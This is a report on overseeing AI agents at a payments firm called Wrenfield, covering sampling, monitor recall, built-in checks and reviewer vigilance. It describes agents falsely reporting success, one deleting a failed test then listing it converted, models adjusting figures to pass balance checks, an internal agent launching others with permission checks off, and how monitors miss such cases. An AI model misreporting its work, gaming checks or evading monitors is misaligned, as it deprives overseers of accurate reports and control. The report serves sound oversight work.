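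*MIL-STD-1916* relaxes inspection more slowly than it tightens it. Inspectors return from tightened to normal inspection only after the supplier has corrected the cause of the failures and five batches in a row have passed. They can move from normal to reduced inspection after ten passes in a row, if production is steady and the government is satisfied with the supplier's quality system. A single failed batch or irregular production ends reduced inspection.

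Wrenfield could treat each month's matches as a batch and pass it if a sample of 299 contains no errors. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% would pass in most months but have only a 5% chance of passing ten in a row, compared with 74% for an agent with an error rate of 0.01%. Reduced checking would therefore go almost entirely to agents far better than the 1% limit requires. A change of model or prompt should reset the count.

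Some work, such as clearing Wrenfield's sanctions alerts, should never move to reduced checking, however long the agent's clean record.

When an agent makes too many errors, more checking stops being a useful response. If periods of full checking become long, *MIL-STD-1916* allows the government to refuse any more of the product until the supplier removes the cause. Sampling then restarts at the tightened level. Wrenfield needs a similar rule. If an agent had an error rate of 10%, reviewers would have to check an average of about 1,900 matches before they saw 50 correct ones in a row, which would take 160 hours. By then people would be redoing most of the agent's work, so the company should take the task away from it until someone has fixed the cause.

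## Using automated monitors to choose what people check

A reviewer who checks 299 random matches spends about 25 hours, mostly looking at correct work. A monitor is software that scores or flags an agent's work, and it can direct some of those hours to the matches most likely to be wrong. Many monitors are language models, which can read all 10,000 of Wrenfield's matches in a month and pick out a few hundred for people to check.

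### What monitors read and produce

The simplest monitors read only the agent's final report. Most read the whole trace, and some can also check the final state of the system, such as whether a refund exists in the database. No monitor can detect an error that leaves no sign in what it reads. At the law firm in Mercor's benchmark, for example, a monitor reading the trace would have found two balances that agreed.

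A monitor can output a single score, but reviewers work faster with more detail. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic uses to look for misuse of its Claude models. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It then reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence reason. A monitor for Wrenfield's matches could report a probable error, its type ("wrong customer"), a priority and the reason ("the payer's name differs from the name on the invoice").

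The overseer can sort items by score into a review queue and have people work down it until their time runs out. At five minutes each, 500 matches take about 42 hours. Ranking by the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it would do is better, because it puts a $20,000 payment with a 10% chance of being wrong ahead of a $100 payment with a 50% chance. A queue suits ledger entries, which staff can correct later. For actions that nobody can undo, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends monitors that run alongside the agent and can stop it or call a person. It also warns that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who respond to it or miss critical failures.

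A monitor's recall is the share of all errors that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. On Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger monitor flagged, and 1% of the others. If a monitor did as well on Wrenfield's 10,000 matches, and 50 of them were wrong, it would flag 39 wrong matches and about 100 correct ones, so its precision would be only 28%. Its recall might also be lower than 78%, because that figure excludes any harmful conversations that both monitors missed.

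### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) contains the most detailed test of monitors for work in which agents report success and nobody checks. It uses 9,876 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program scores each conversation by comparing the final state of the system with the correct one, so the score doesn't depend on whether the agent claims success.

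The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. Advani counted a failure as a false success if, in its last message, the agent claimed to have completed an action, such as processing a refund, and admitted no failure. A program applied this rule by searching for set phrases, and a human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5%.

| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False successes as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
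| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

There were 616 false successes, about 6% of all conversations. The share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, but in these cases it used that reasoning to argue that the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had.

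In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which may be why false success was so rare there. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one domain worked this way and it produced only 15 false successes. If it is right, work like Wrenfield's should resemble the airline and shop tasks, because no customer is watching while an agent matches payments or runs a backup.

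Advani found the same behaviour in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to use email, payment and shopping apps. These agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o, and recorded either success or failure in a database when they finished. When agents failed a task and recorded a status, they recorded success 75.8% of the time. This figure excludes two agent designs that never recorded a failure.

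### Why the language-model judges did badly

Advani gave conversations to five language models and asked each whether the agent had completed the task and how confident the model was in its answer. A monitor's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Advani also trained three classifiers on labelled conversations and tested them on tasks not in the training data.

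| Monitor | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 |
| Classifier using counts of words and word pairs | 0.85 |
| The same counts with decision trees | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, a small neural network | 0.83 |

The score given for each of the five judges is its best under any of the instructions Advani tried. Advani asked the judges to go through a checklist or to work turn by turn, and gave three of them the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of these changes. The decision-tree classifier was also faster, taking about a millisecond per conversation, compared with four seconds for a judge.

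Advani attributes this to the judges taking confident language as evidence of completion. Among failed conversations, they consistently rated those in which the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than those in which it claimed success. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the best score was still only 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's last message, and 0.61 when Advani removed everything the agent had said. The judges evidently also had trouble telling from the tool calls and their results whether the agent had done the right thing.

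The classifiers may have had an unfair advantage, because a failure counted as a false success only if it contained a claim of completion, while the real successes didn't have to contain one. A classifier could therefore score well partly by recognising claims of completion, whether or not they were true. Advani hid the 30 most telling words and phrases from one classifier and its score hardly changed, which suggests any advantage was small but doesn't rule one out.

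The AppWorld results are much weaker evidence against judges. The best judge scored 0.54 and a classifier 0.95, but the test was to distinguish false successes from admitted failures. A perfect judge would mark both groups as not having completed the task, and so would score 0.5. Distinguishing the two groups is also of little practical use, since an overseer can look up in the database whether an agent claimed success.

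It is more useful for an overseer to compare monitors by the share of false successes reviewers would find if they checked the most suspicious 10% of conversations. Advani reports that the classifier's flags would include 72% of the false successes, and the best judge's only 13%. Their precision figures, 58% for the judge and 50% for the classifier, aren't directly comparable, because nearly half of the conversations in the judge's test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. If the judge were used where 7% of conversations were false successes, only about one in nine of its flags would be right.

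The 72% is probably too high for new tasks. A classifier that catches so many with so few flags must have a score above 0.9. That matches Advani's easier test, where the same tasks appeared in the training and test data. With a score of 0.83, a typical classifier would catch a little under half.

Classifiers also need examples from the work they will monitor. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled false successes and 100 admitted failures from the new domain raised this to 0.83. Wrenfield would struggle to collect that many errors, because if one match in 200 is wrong, reviewers would have to check about 20,000 random matches to find 100 wrong ones.

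The judges in this test are now old models, and newer evidence is more favourable to judges, though it comes from different tasks. Transluce, an AI research organisation, used a language-model judge on 8,600 real sessions with coding agents (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). The judge followed a detailed rubric with worked examples, and marked whether each case was severe and whether it was a "tough call". It found that agents had severely oversold their success in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then listed the tests as converted. The language model that graded Mercor's accounting tasks nearly always agreed with experts, but it had a list of what a correct answer contained.

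Neither result shows that a newer judge would pass Advani's test, because the deleted test was visible in the trace and Mercor's experts already knew the answers. If a Wrenfield agent credited the wrong customer and gave a plausible reason, the error would not be visible in the trace, and nobody would already know the right answer. Before relying on any monitor, Wrenfield should measure how many of its own agents' errors the monitor misses.

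### Checking what the monitor did not flag

Reviewers who check only flagged items can measure a monitor's precision but not its recall. Suppose the monitor flags 500 of Wrenfield's 10,000 matches, and reviewers check all 500 and find 60 errors. The precision is 12%, but the recall could be anything from a few per cent to nearly 100%, because nobody knows how many errors are among the other 9,500. If the monitor gets worse, reviewers will find fewer errors each month, and the matching will seem to be improving.

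To find out, reviewers should check a random sample of the unflagged matches as well. Suppose they check 300 and find one error. Each match in the sample represents 9,500/300, or about 32, so the estimate is 32 errors among the unflagged matches and

60 + 32 = 92

in the whole month. The monitor caught an estimated 60 out of 92, or 65%.

That estimate is very uncertain, because the number of errors the monitor missed is extrapolated from a single error in the sample. By the bounds used for audit samples, one error in 300 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.6% at 5% risk. At that rate, there would be 152 errors among the unflagged matches and 212 in total, and the monitor would have caught only 28% of them. At the other extreme, it may have caught about 97%. Even if the 300 matches had contained no errors, it could have caught as few as 39%.

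A larger sample narrows the range slowly. If reviewers checked 1,200 unflagged matches and found four errors, the estimate would still be 65%, and the lower limit would rise only to about 45%. Wrenfield can get the same benefit by combining four months of samples, as long as neither the agent nor the monitor changes.

The company can also use the sample to estimate whether the ledger is good enough. After reviewers correct the 61 errors they found, about 31 probably remain, well within Wrenfield's limit of 100. But there could be about 150, so the company can't rule out an error rate above 1%.

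Checking 800 random matches would also take 67 hours and give a similarly uncertain estimate of the total number of errors, but reviewers would expect to find only about seven errors instead of 61. The monitor therefore saves a lot of work in correcting errors but hardly any in estimating how many there are.

All this assumes that reviewers recognise the errors they look at. If they miss the same share of errors in flagged and unflagged matches, the estimated recall doesn't change, although the true number of errors is higher. But they are more likely to notice an error when a flag shows them where to look. Suppose they notice 90% of the errors in flagged matches and 50% in unflagged ones. There are then about 67 errors in the flagged matches and 63 in the unflagged ones, so the monitor's recall is 51%, not the estimated 65%. Wrenfield can reduce this bias by mixing the two groups and hiding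 the flags until the reviewer has reached a verdict, though the reviewer must then judge each match without the monitor's explanation.

### Weighting the results

The same arithmetic works when reviewers check different shares of several groups. Each error they find counts as 1 divided by the probability that they would have selected that item. Suppose that Wrenfield divides the next month's matches by score:

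| Monitor's score | Matches | Share checked | Errors found | Weight of each | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 100% | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 20% | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Low | 8,000 | 2.5% | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Reviewers have checked 1,000 matches and found 65 errors. Ignoring the weights would give an error rate of 6.5%, but the correct estimate is 120 errors in 10,000 matches, or 1.2%. This estimate is fragile because the single error found in the low group accounts for 40 of the estimated 120 errors. If reviewers had found two errors in that group, the estimate would have been 160.

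Weighting works only if every item has some chance of selection and someone records that chance at the time. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, study the related problem of judging a new agent from an old one's logs. They weight each logged observation by how often the new agent would meet that situation, relative to how often it appears in the logs. Situations rare in the logs get large weights, which make the estimate imprecise. If a situation never appears, collecting more logs from the old agent doesn't help, so Li and colleagues aim a limited number of test runs at these "blind spots". If Wrenfield's new matching agent also handles refunds, which the old one sent to staff, the company needs to check refunds separately.

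A method called prediction-powered inference uses the monitor's scores for all the items, including those that nobody checks. It starts with the number of errors that the monitor predicts and corrects this using a random sample:

estimated error rate = average prediction for all items + average of (actual result − prediction) in the sample,

where the actual result is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct item. Suppose that, based on earlier months, Wrenfield's monitor predicts a 12% chance of error for each of 500 flagged matches and 0.33% for each of the other 9,500. It therefore predicts 92 errors. Reviewers check 300 matches drawn at random from all 10,000 and find four errors. A simple estimate would be 4/300, or 133 errors in the month. But 21 of the 300 happen to be flagged matches, when the expected number is 15. For this sample, the monitor predicts 3.45 errors, so it was too low by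 0.55 in 300, or about 18 in 10,000. The corrected estimate is 92 + 18 = 110.

The correction keeps a bad monitor from biasing the estimate, as long as the sample is random and the monitor wasn't trained on it. The method helps more when the monitor's predictions closely follow the actual errors. Wrenfield's monitor misses a third of the errors, and 88% of the matches it flags are correct, so using it would improve the estimate only as much as checking about 23 more matches. If the correlation between predictions and results were 0.9, the same 300 checks would give as precise an estimate as more than 1,500 checks without the monitor, but few monitors come close to that correlation when errors are rare.

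### Protecting the random share

The random sample is easy to cut when reviewers are busy. In the example, reviewers found 60 errors in 500 flagged matches and one error in 300 unflagged matches, so a manager who judges the work by errors found will want to stop checking unflagged matches. U.S. Bank and TD Bank both neglected their tests of transactions below the alert threshold.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a rule against this for a different kind of check, the comprehension audit. They worry that people at leading AI companies no longer understand the code they are responsible for, now that AI writes most of it. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or software and question the team responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. If the team fails, the company must pause any release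 that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

The auditors can choose work because it is important or new, because it comes from a team they haven't audited yet, or because there are signs that few people reviewed it. Bodkin and colleagues also want them to choose some audits at random, from the whole company or within each team, so that the results show trends. While preparing an audit, the auditors may decide that it isn't needed and write a short report explaining why. But they must go ahead with any audit they selected at random, because if they could cancel the ones that looked fine, the rest would no longer be a random sample.

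If teams would fail a quarter of audits, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, according to the formula for samples without errors. If teams would fail only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that auditors then have to rely more on warning signs to find problems early. Auditing the same team 17 times, however, would reveal little about the others.

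Wrenfield could adopt the same rule by drawing the 300 unflagged matches before anyone looks at them and not letting reviewers swap any for more interesting cases. If time runs short, reviewers should skip flagged matches at the bottom of the queue rather than any of the 300, and record the lower share of flagged matches checked so that the weights stay correct.

### Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

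Anthropic monitors the agents its own staff use and describes the system in an appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026). According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), language models read the agents' traffic after the event. They read all the reasoning and replies from common agent programs, but without the prompts. They also read samples with the prompts included: 25% of potentially consequential tool calls in common coding programs, 0.2% of other traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A further stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 runs a week for researchers to read.

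Low sampling rates are reasonable for low-risk traffic, but the blog reports that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor reads one run in 500 and has about a 2% chance of seeing at least one of ten bad runs. Each bad run it did see would represent an estimated 500 bad runs in that traffic.

Monitors could not select some agents' work for human review because they did not cover it. An employee whose use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started others with their permission checks turned off, and staff discovered them only because one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did. Anthropic's *Improving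 our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's case in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' own misaligned behaviour was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

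Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Earlier in the year, METR had tested the monitoring more directly by having a staff member spend three weeks trying to get past it. According to the blog, this exposed several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

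A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology requests were off for about 133 million exchanges, which were all the traffic from outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers received nothing from this traffic and had no sign that anything was missing. Anthropic later searched the exchanges it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. A count of flags for each source of traffic would have shown the gap much sooner, as a chart of alerts would have at Starling. Wrenfield should compare the number of matches its monitor scored each night with the number of lines on the bank statement.

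## Checks built into the work itself

Comparing two counts doesn't require a reviewer or a language model, and the result doesn't depend on how confidently the agent reported success. Such checks make hidden failures visible. Wrenfield could build four of them into its agents' work.

| Check | What goes in | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the backup | Last night's backup and an empty server | An empty or damaged file, or a restore that takes too long | Data that was wrong or missing before the backup ran |
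| Recompute the balance | The opening balance and every entry since | A reported total that the entries don't produce | Wrong entries that still add up |
| Compare scheduled jobs with jobs that ran | The schedule and the log | A job that never started | A job missing from the schedule, or one that ran badly |
| Raise an alarm when a report is late | A deadline and a message after each success | A job that crashed or never started, or a broken mail system | A false report of success |

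### Restoring the backup

A backup job can finish without an error in the log and still produce a file nobody can use. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's book on running large online services, says only a full restore proves that a backup works, because any step of a recovery can fail on its own. The backup may be empty, there may be no spare machines to load it onto, or the tapes may be in a vault that closes at night. The restore may also take too long, which a timed rehearsal would have revealed at GitLab in 2017. Its snapshot was sound, but copying it took 18 hours because the disks were limited to about 60 megabits a second.

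GitLab now automates these tests. Every day a program restores its main databases to a new server and runs queries on them. Every hour another program picks a disk of customers' code at random, restores a snapshot of it and looks for recent changes, because a month-old backup can also restore perfectly. Once a quarter, staff also rehearse a disaster and measure how long recovery takes and how much data they would lose. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends running the whole application on the restored data, since the application may be unable to use a database that opens correctly.

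At Wrenfield, the test could load each backup onto an empty server, count the records in every table and confirm that the newest record is from yesterday. It should compare the counts with figures taken directly from the live database when the backup ran, not with the agent's report.

Restoring from a backup cannot recover data that was never backed up. In February 2012, a faulty clean-up program at Google Music began deleting tracks that customers wanted to keep. A month later, a customer complained that songs were being skipped, and engineers found about 600,000 tracks missing. The backup tapes held 436,223 of them. The program had deleted the other 161,000 or so before Google could back them up. Google replaced most of these with copies from its own store and had customers' software upload the rest again.

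To catch such losses earlier, Google runs separate programs that search stored data for contradictions. Gmail's programs find inconsistencies within 24 hours, and Google Drive's confirm that the files in storage match the folder listings. The rules are hard to get right because overly strict ones fail on legitimate changes, so engineers stop using them, while loose ones miss damage. Google advises checking only conditions whose failure would devastate users. A payments firm, for example, could check that every customer's balance equals the sum of that customer's entries.

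### Recomputing the balance

In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models break this kind of rule. They gave six models sets of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses. For each set, the model had to write the ledger entries, cite the documents behind each entry and report the closing balance sheet. Of the 710 sets, 480 were consistent. The other 230 contained a planted contradiction, and the right response was to identify it and leave the accounts blank. The best model, GPT-5, produced an exactly correct balance sheet for 46% of the consistent sets.

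A program also calculated the balance sheet that each model's entries implied. DeepSeek Chat's entries implied the correct balance sheet 47% of the time, but the one it reported was correct only 7% of the time. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. Recomputing the balance sheet from the entries would therefore catch many errors with almost no effort. Companies probably shouldn't ask an agent for the total at all, since the company's accounting software can add up the entries.

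Even when the total agrees with the entries, the entries may be wrong or incomplete. Grok-4.3 wrote only 40% of the expected number of entries, yet its balance sheets were largely consistent with the entries it did write. On a smaller set of 143 records, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents in 52% of the entries where it had the right accounts and amount. If Wrenfield's agent credits a payment to the wrong customer, every sum in the ledger still adds up. Only a record from outside the ledger, such as the customer's payment advice, would reveal the error.

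### Agents that repair figures to pass the check

Tumpati and colleagues also used the recomputed balance as feedback. If a model's balance sheet did not match its entries, the program sent back the differences, for example that the model had reported current assets of $48,500 when its entries gave $51,300. The model could then revise its answer once, without being shown the true figures. On the 143-record set, this raised the share of exact balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

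The same feedback made all three models worse at identifying contradictory documents. Gemini 3 Flash identified three fewer (a drop of 13 points), Qwen four fewer (17 points) and Claude Haiku 4.5 twelve fewer (52 points). The set had only 23 contradictory records, so Gemini's drop could be chance. A second round of feedback increased Gemini's loss to five records, which is harder to attribute to chance, and improved its balance sheets by only another three points.

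In one set of contradictory documents, a business had charged a customer no sales tax because of an exemption certificate that had expired. If a model misses the expiry date and prepares the accounts, it receives a message about arithmetic. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that such messages push the model to make the figures agree when it should question the documents, although they didn't study what happens inside the models.

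The check requires two figures to agree, so an agent can pass it by finding the mistake or by changing a figure, which it may do without intending to deceive. If Wrenfield's agent learns that the ledger is $2,800 short, it might post $2,800 to a suspense account, where bookkeepers put items they can't yet explain, and the check would then pass. Wrenfield should keep the agent's first answer and record every change it makes after a failed check. If the agent can't name a document that explains the difference, the case should go to a person. A separate check for contradictory documents, run before the agent sees any differences, might avoid some of the losses in *FinBalance*, though *FinBalance* didn't test this.

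Ordinary programs can also do harm when they repair what they check. Wu's daily audit of the personal-assistant system could correct the job schedule as well as inspect it, and an error in how it compared entries made it add the same duplicate job three times. Wu has since limited the audits to inspection. Google had more success when it extended its Drive checks to fix mismatched files automatically, which in 2013 turned a potential emergency into a routine bug. Automatic repair seems reasonable where there is one right answer and the program can confirm it, which is rarely true of an unexplained difference in a ledger.

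### Reports that fail to arrive

A job that has crashed may be unable to report its own failure, and a failure message may never arrive, as happened at GitLab. The remedy is for each job to report success and for a separate program to raise an alarm if that report is late, whatever the reason. Google recommends this for recovery tests. If Wrenfield's backups normally finish by 3 a.m., a timer could alert someone at 4 a.m. unless it has received 13 reports, one for each database.

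The alarm doesn't help if the agent falsely reports success, so the restore test itself should send the report, including the number of records and the date of the newest one. After its outage, GitLab set up a public page on the state of its backups. Ten days after the outage, the page showed the latest export was three days old, because engineers had suspended exports while rebuilding the standby servers. Readers could have missed this if the page had said only "backup system normal".

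Comparing the schedule with the log catches some of the same failures and doesn't require the job to do anything. Wu adopted a version of this check after a finished job never ran. Two earlier safeguards had missed the problem because one searched for only one of two possible warnings, and the other reported success without confirming that the computer had accepted the new schedule. At every audit, a program now compares the list of jobs that should exist with the computer's actual schedule.

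The program that waits for reports can fail too. When Wu's monitoring script stopped running for a week, nothing was checking it. The script now updates a file each time it runs, and an independent job checks the file's age. Wrenfield could run two such programs on different machines and have each raise an alarm if the other stops reporting.

### Keeping the check separate

A check should not rely on the agent for its evidence, or on the system whose failure it is meant to report. During the nine-hour outage in Wu's system, the gateway that carried messages to the user went down. One alarm stayed silent because a quiet-hours rule blocked every channel, including the one for emergencies. A second program logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without confirming that the gateway worked. Wu now sends alerts about the gateway by a route that doesn't pass through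 it.

At Wrenfield, the checking program should have its own read-only connection to the bank, and the agent should not have permission to change the program, its thresholds or its results. Agents may also report differently when someone else can check the facts. Advani found that false reports of success were rare in the telecom tasks, where the customer could check the state of the system.

A check can also rely on the same assumptions as the work it tests. One component of Wu's system looked for a file in three places, none of them correct. Its tests passed because they used a practice file stored where the component looked. An agent that writes both a program and its tests can easily make the same mistake, so someone else should write the tests, using real records.

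Finally, a check needs three possible results: passed, failed and could not run. The third should raise an alarm just as a failure does. Wu's audit once counted the checks that had failed but not those that had crashed, and it reported that every rule held.

### Causing the fault on purpose

Of the 827 checks in Wu's audit, 67 did nothing for months. Their code was in one field of a configuration file, but the program that ran them read a different, empty field. It executed the empty code without an error and recorded a pass every time. Wu found the fault only when a new check passed despite a test that created the problem it was supposed to detect.

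Wu now tests every new check by causing the fault it is meant to detect, confirming that the check reports it, and then undoing the fault. This practice also exposed checks that searched the system for a piece of text and found it in their own code.

Waiting for a real fault is a slow way to test a check. Wrenfield's backups break about once in 200 days, so even a perfect weekly test has a 16% chance of passing every week for a year. A year of passes therefore can't show that the test works. Staff can instead delete a table from a copy of a backup and run the test on that copy, which takes minutes. They could also credit a payment twice in a copy of the ledger, or hold back one job's success report and see whether anyone gets an alert. They should try small faults as well as large ones, because a test that detects an empty database may miss a table that has lost 2% of its rows.

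Some companies test people and systems together. Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries* describes annual drills in which engineers cause real outages to see whether systems respond as expected. The Google Music recovery began a few weeks after one of these drills, and the team used a tool it had tried in the drill to identify which of more than 5,000 tapes it needed. Even so, a contractor failed to send 1,862 of the tapes at first. A firm of Wrenfield's size should practise on copies, since it may not be able to recover from an outage it causes.

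Testing a system by deliberately causing faults covers only the faults someone has thought of. Wu ran 16 such tests, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected gaps. The system detected all 16 faults only after Wu added checks for the gaps that the first round exposed.

### A second agent as checker

An ordinary program can't catch some errors, such as when the agent assigns a payment with a garbled reference to the wrong customer. A company might ask a second agent to review these decisions. How much this helps depends on whether the two agents make the same mistakes. Suppose Wrenfield's matching agent makes 50 errors a month and a second agent has a 10% chance of missing each one, whatever its cause. About five errors would get through. But if the second agent confuses similar names as the first does, it could miss nearly all 50.

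Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore share a larger proportion of the errors they still make. When a model's answers were used to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

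Adding more models brings less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula for clustered samples, the nine votes are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

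Using different models doesn't make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and errors remained correlated across model families, prompt styles and training runs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

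These studies compare answers to set questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests something closer to checking an agent's work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Two reviews by Claude found 43% of the 150 errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%, but still missed 65 errors.

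The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the mixture, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair. The smallest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the same session. The percentages are rough, partly because the program that scored the reviews could count an error as found if a review named the right line but explained the error wrongly. In other runs, mixed pairs found as few as 45% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews as few as 30%.

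A second opinion is more useful for finding doubtful cases than for settling them by vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%. So in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model had given the correct answer, and a person looking into the disagreement could have found it. The drawback is that models can disagree often. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 items, so people would have had to review the other 681, and 9% of the unanimous answers were still wrong.

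Wrenfield would do better with one capable second agent that works from different evidence. It should receive the bank statement and the customer's payment advice and choose the customer without seeing the first agent's choice or explanation. If the two disagree, a person should decide. Staff should also test the second agent, like any other check, on planted errors. Wu uses a language model to criticise the previous day's output. It has caught at least one fabrication, but it also reported that a complete message had been cut short, because of a fault in how it sampled the text.

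## Keeping reviewers able to find rare errors

Wrenfield still needs people to check the random sample, work through the flagged matches and resolve disagreements between two agents. If one match in 200 is wrong, someone who checks 300 random matches a month will see one or two errors. Psychologists have studied searches like this for over twenty years, mostly with images, and found that people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

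### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe thought that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half could press a key to correct their previous answer.

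| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed without corrections | Tools missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but answered "no" too quickly, out of habit. This is probably only part of the explanation. Each group had just ten people, and even after corrections, people missed more tools when tools were rare. Later eye-tracking studies found that people often never looked at the rare target.

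Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare targets more often than common ones. For *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked the participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in how often people missed rare and common targets. The result depends on people reporting their own thoughts accurately.

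A particular kind of target can be very rare even when targets in general are not. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from a phone game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At Wrenfield, a reviewer who checks 300 matches a month will encounter about 18 errors a year. If there are six kinds of error, each kind will come up about once every four months.

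Warning people that targets will be rare does little good. Fleck and Mitroff told participants that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "no" automatically, and those who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of the tools. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. This also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

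### Complacency with automation

A reviewer of an agent's work sees the agent's answer, which is usually right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how this affects people. They may accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), stop paying close attention because the system seems reliable (complacency), or be more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own (anchoring). People who have to approve an agent's actions many times a day also develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve.

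Skills decline too. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers used shortcuts to judge coding agents, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence on AI agents is self-reported, but it fits the older research on automation.

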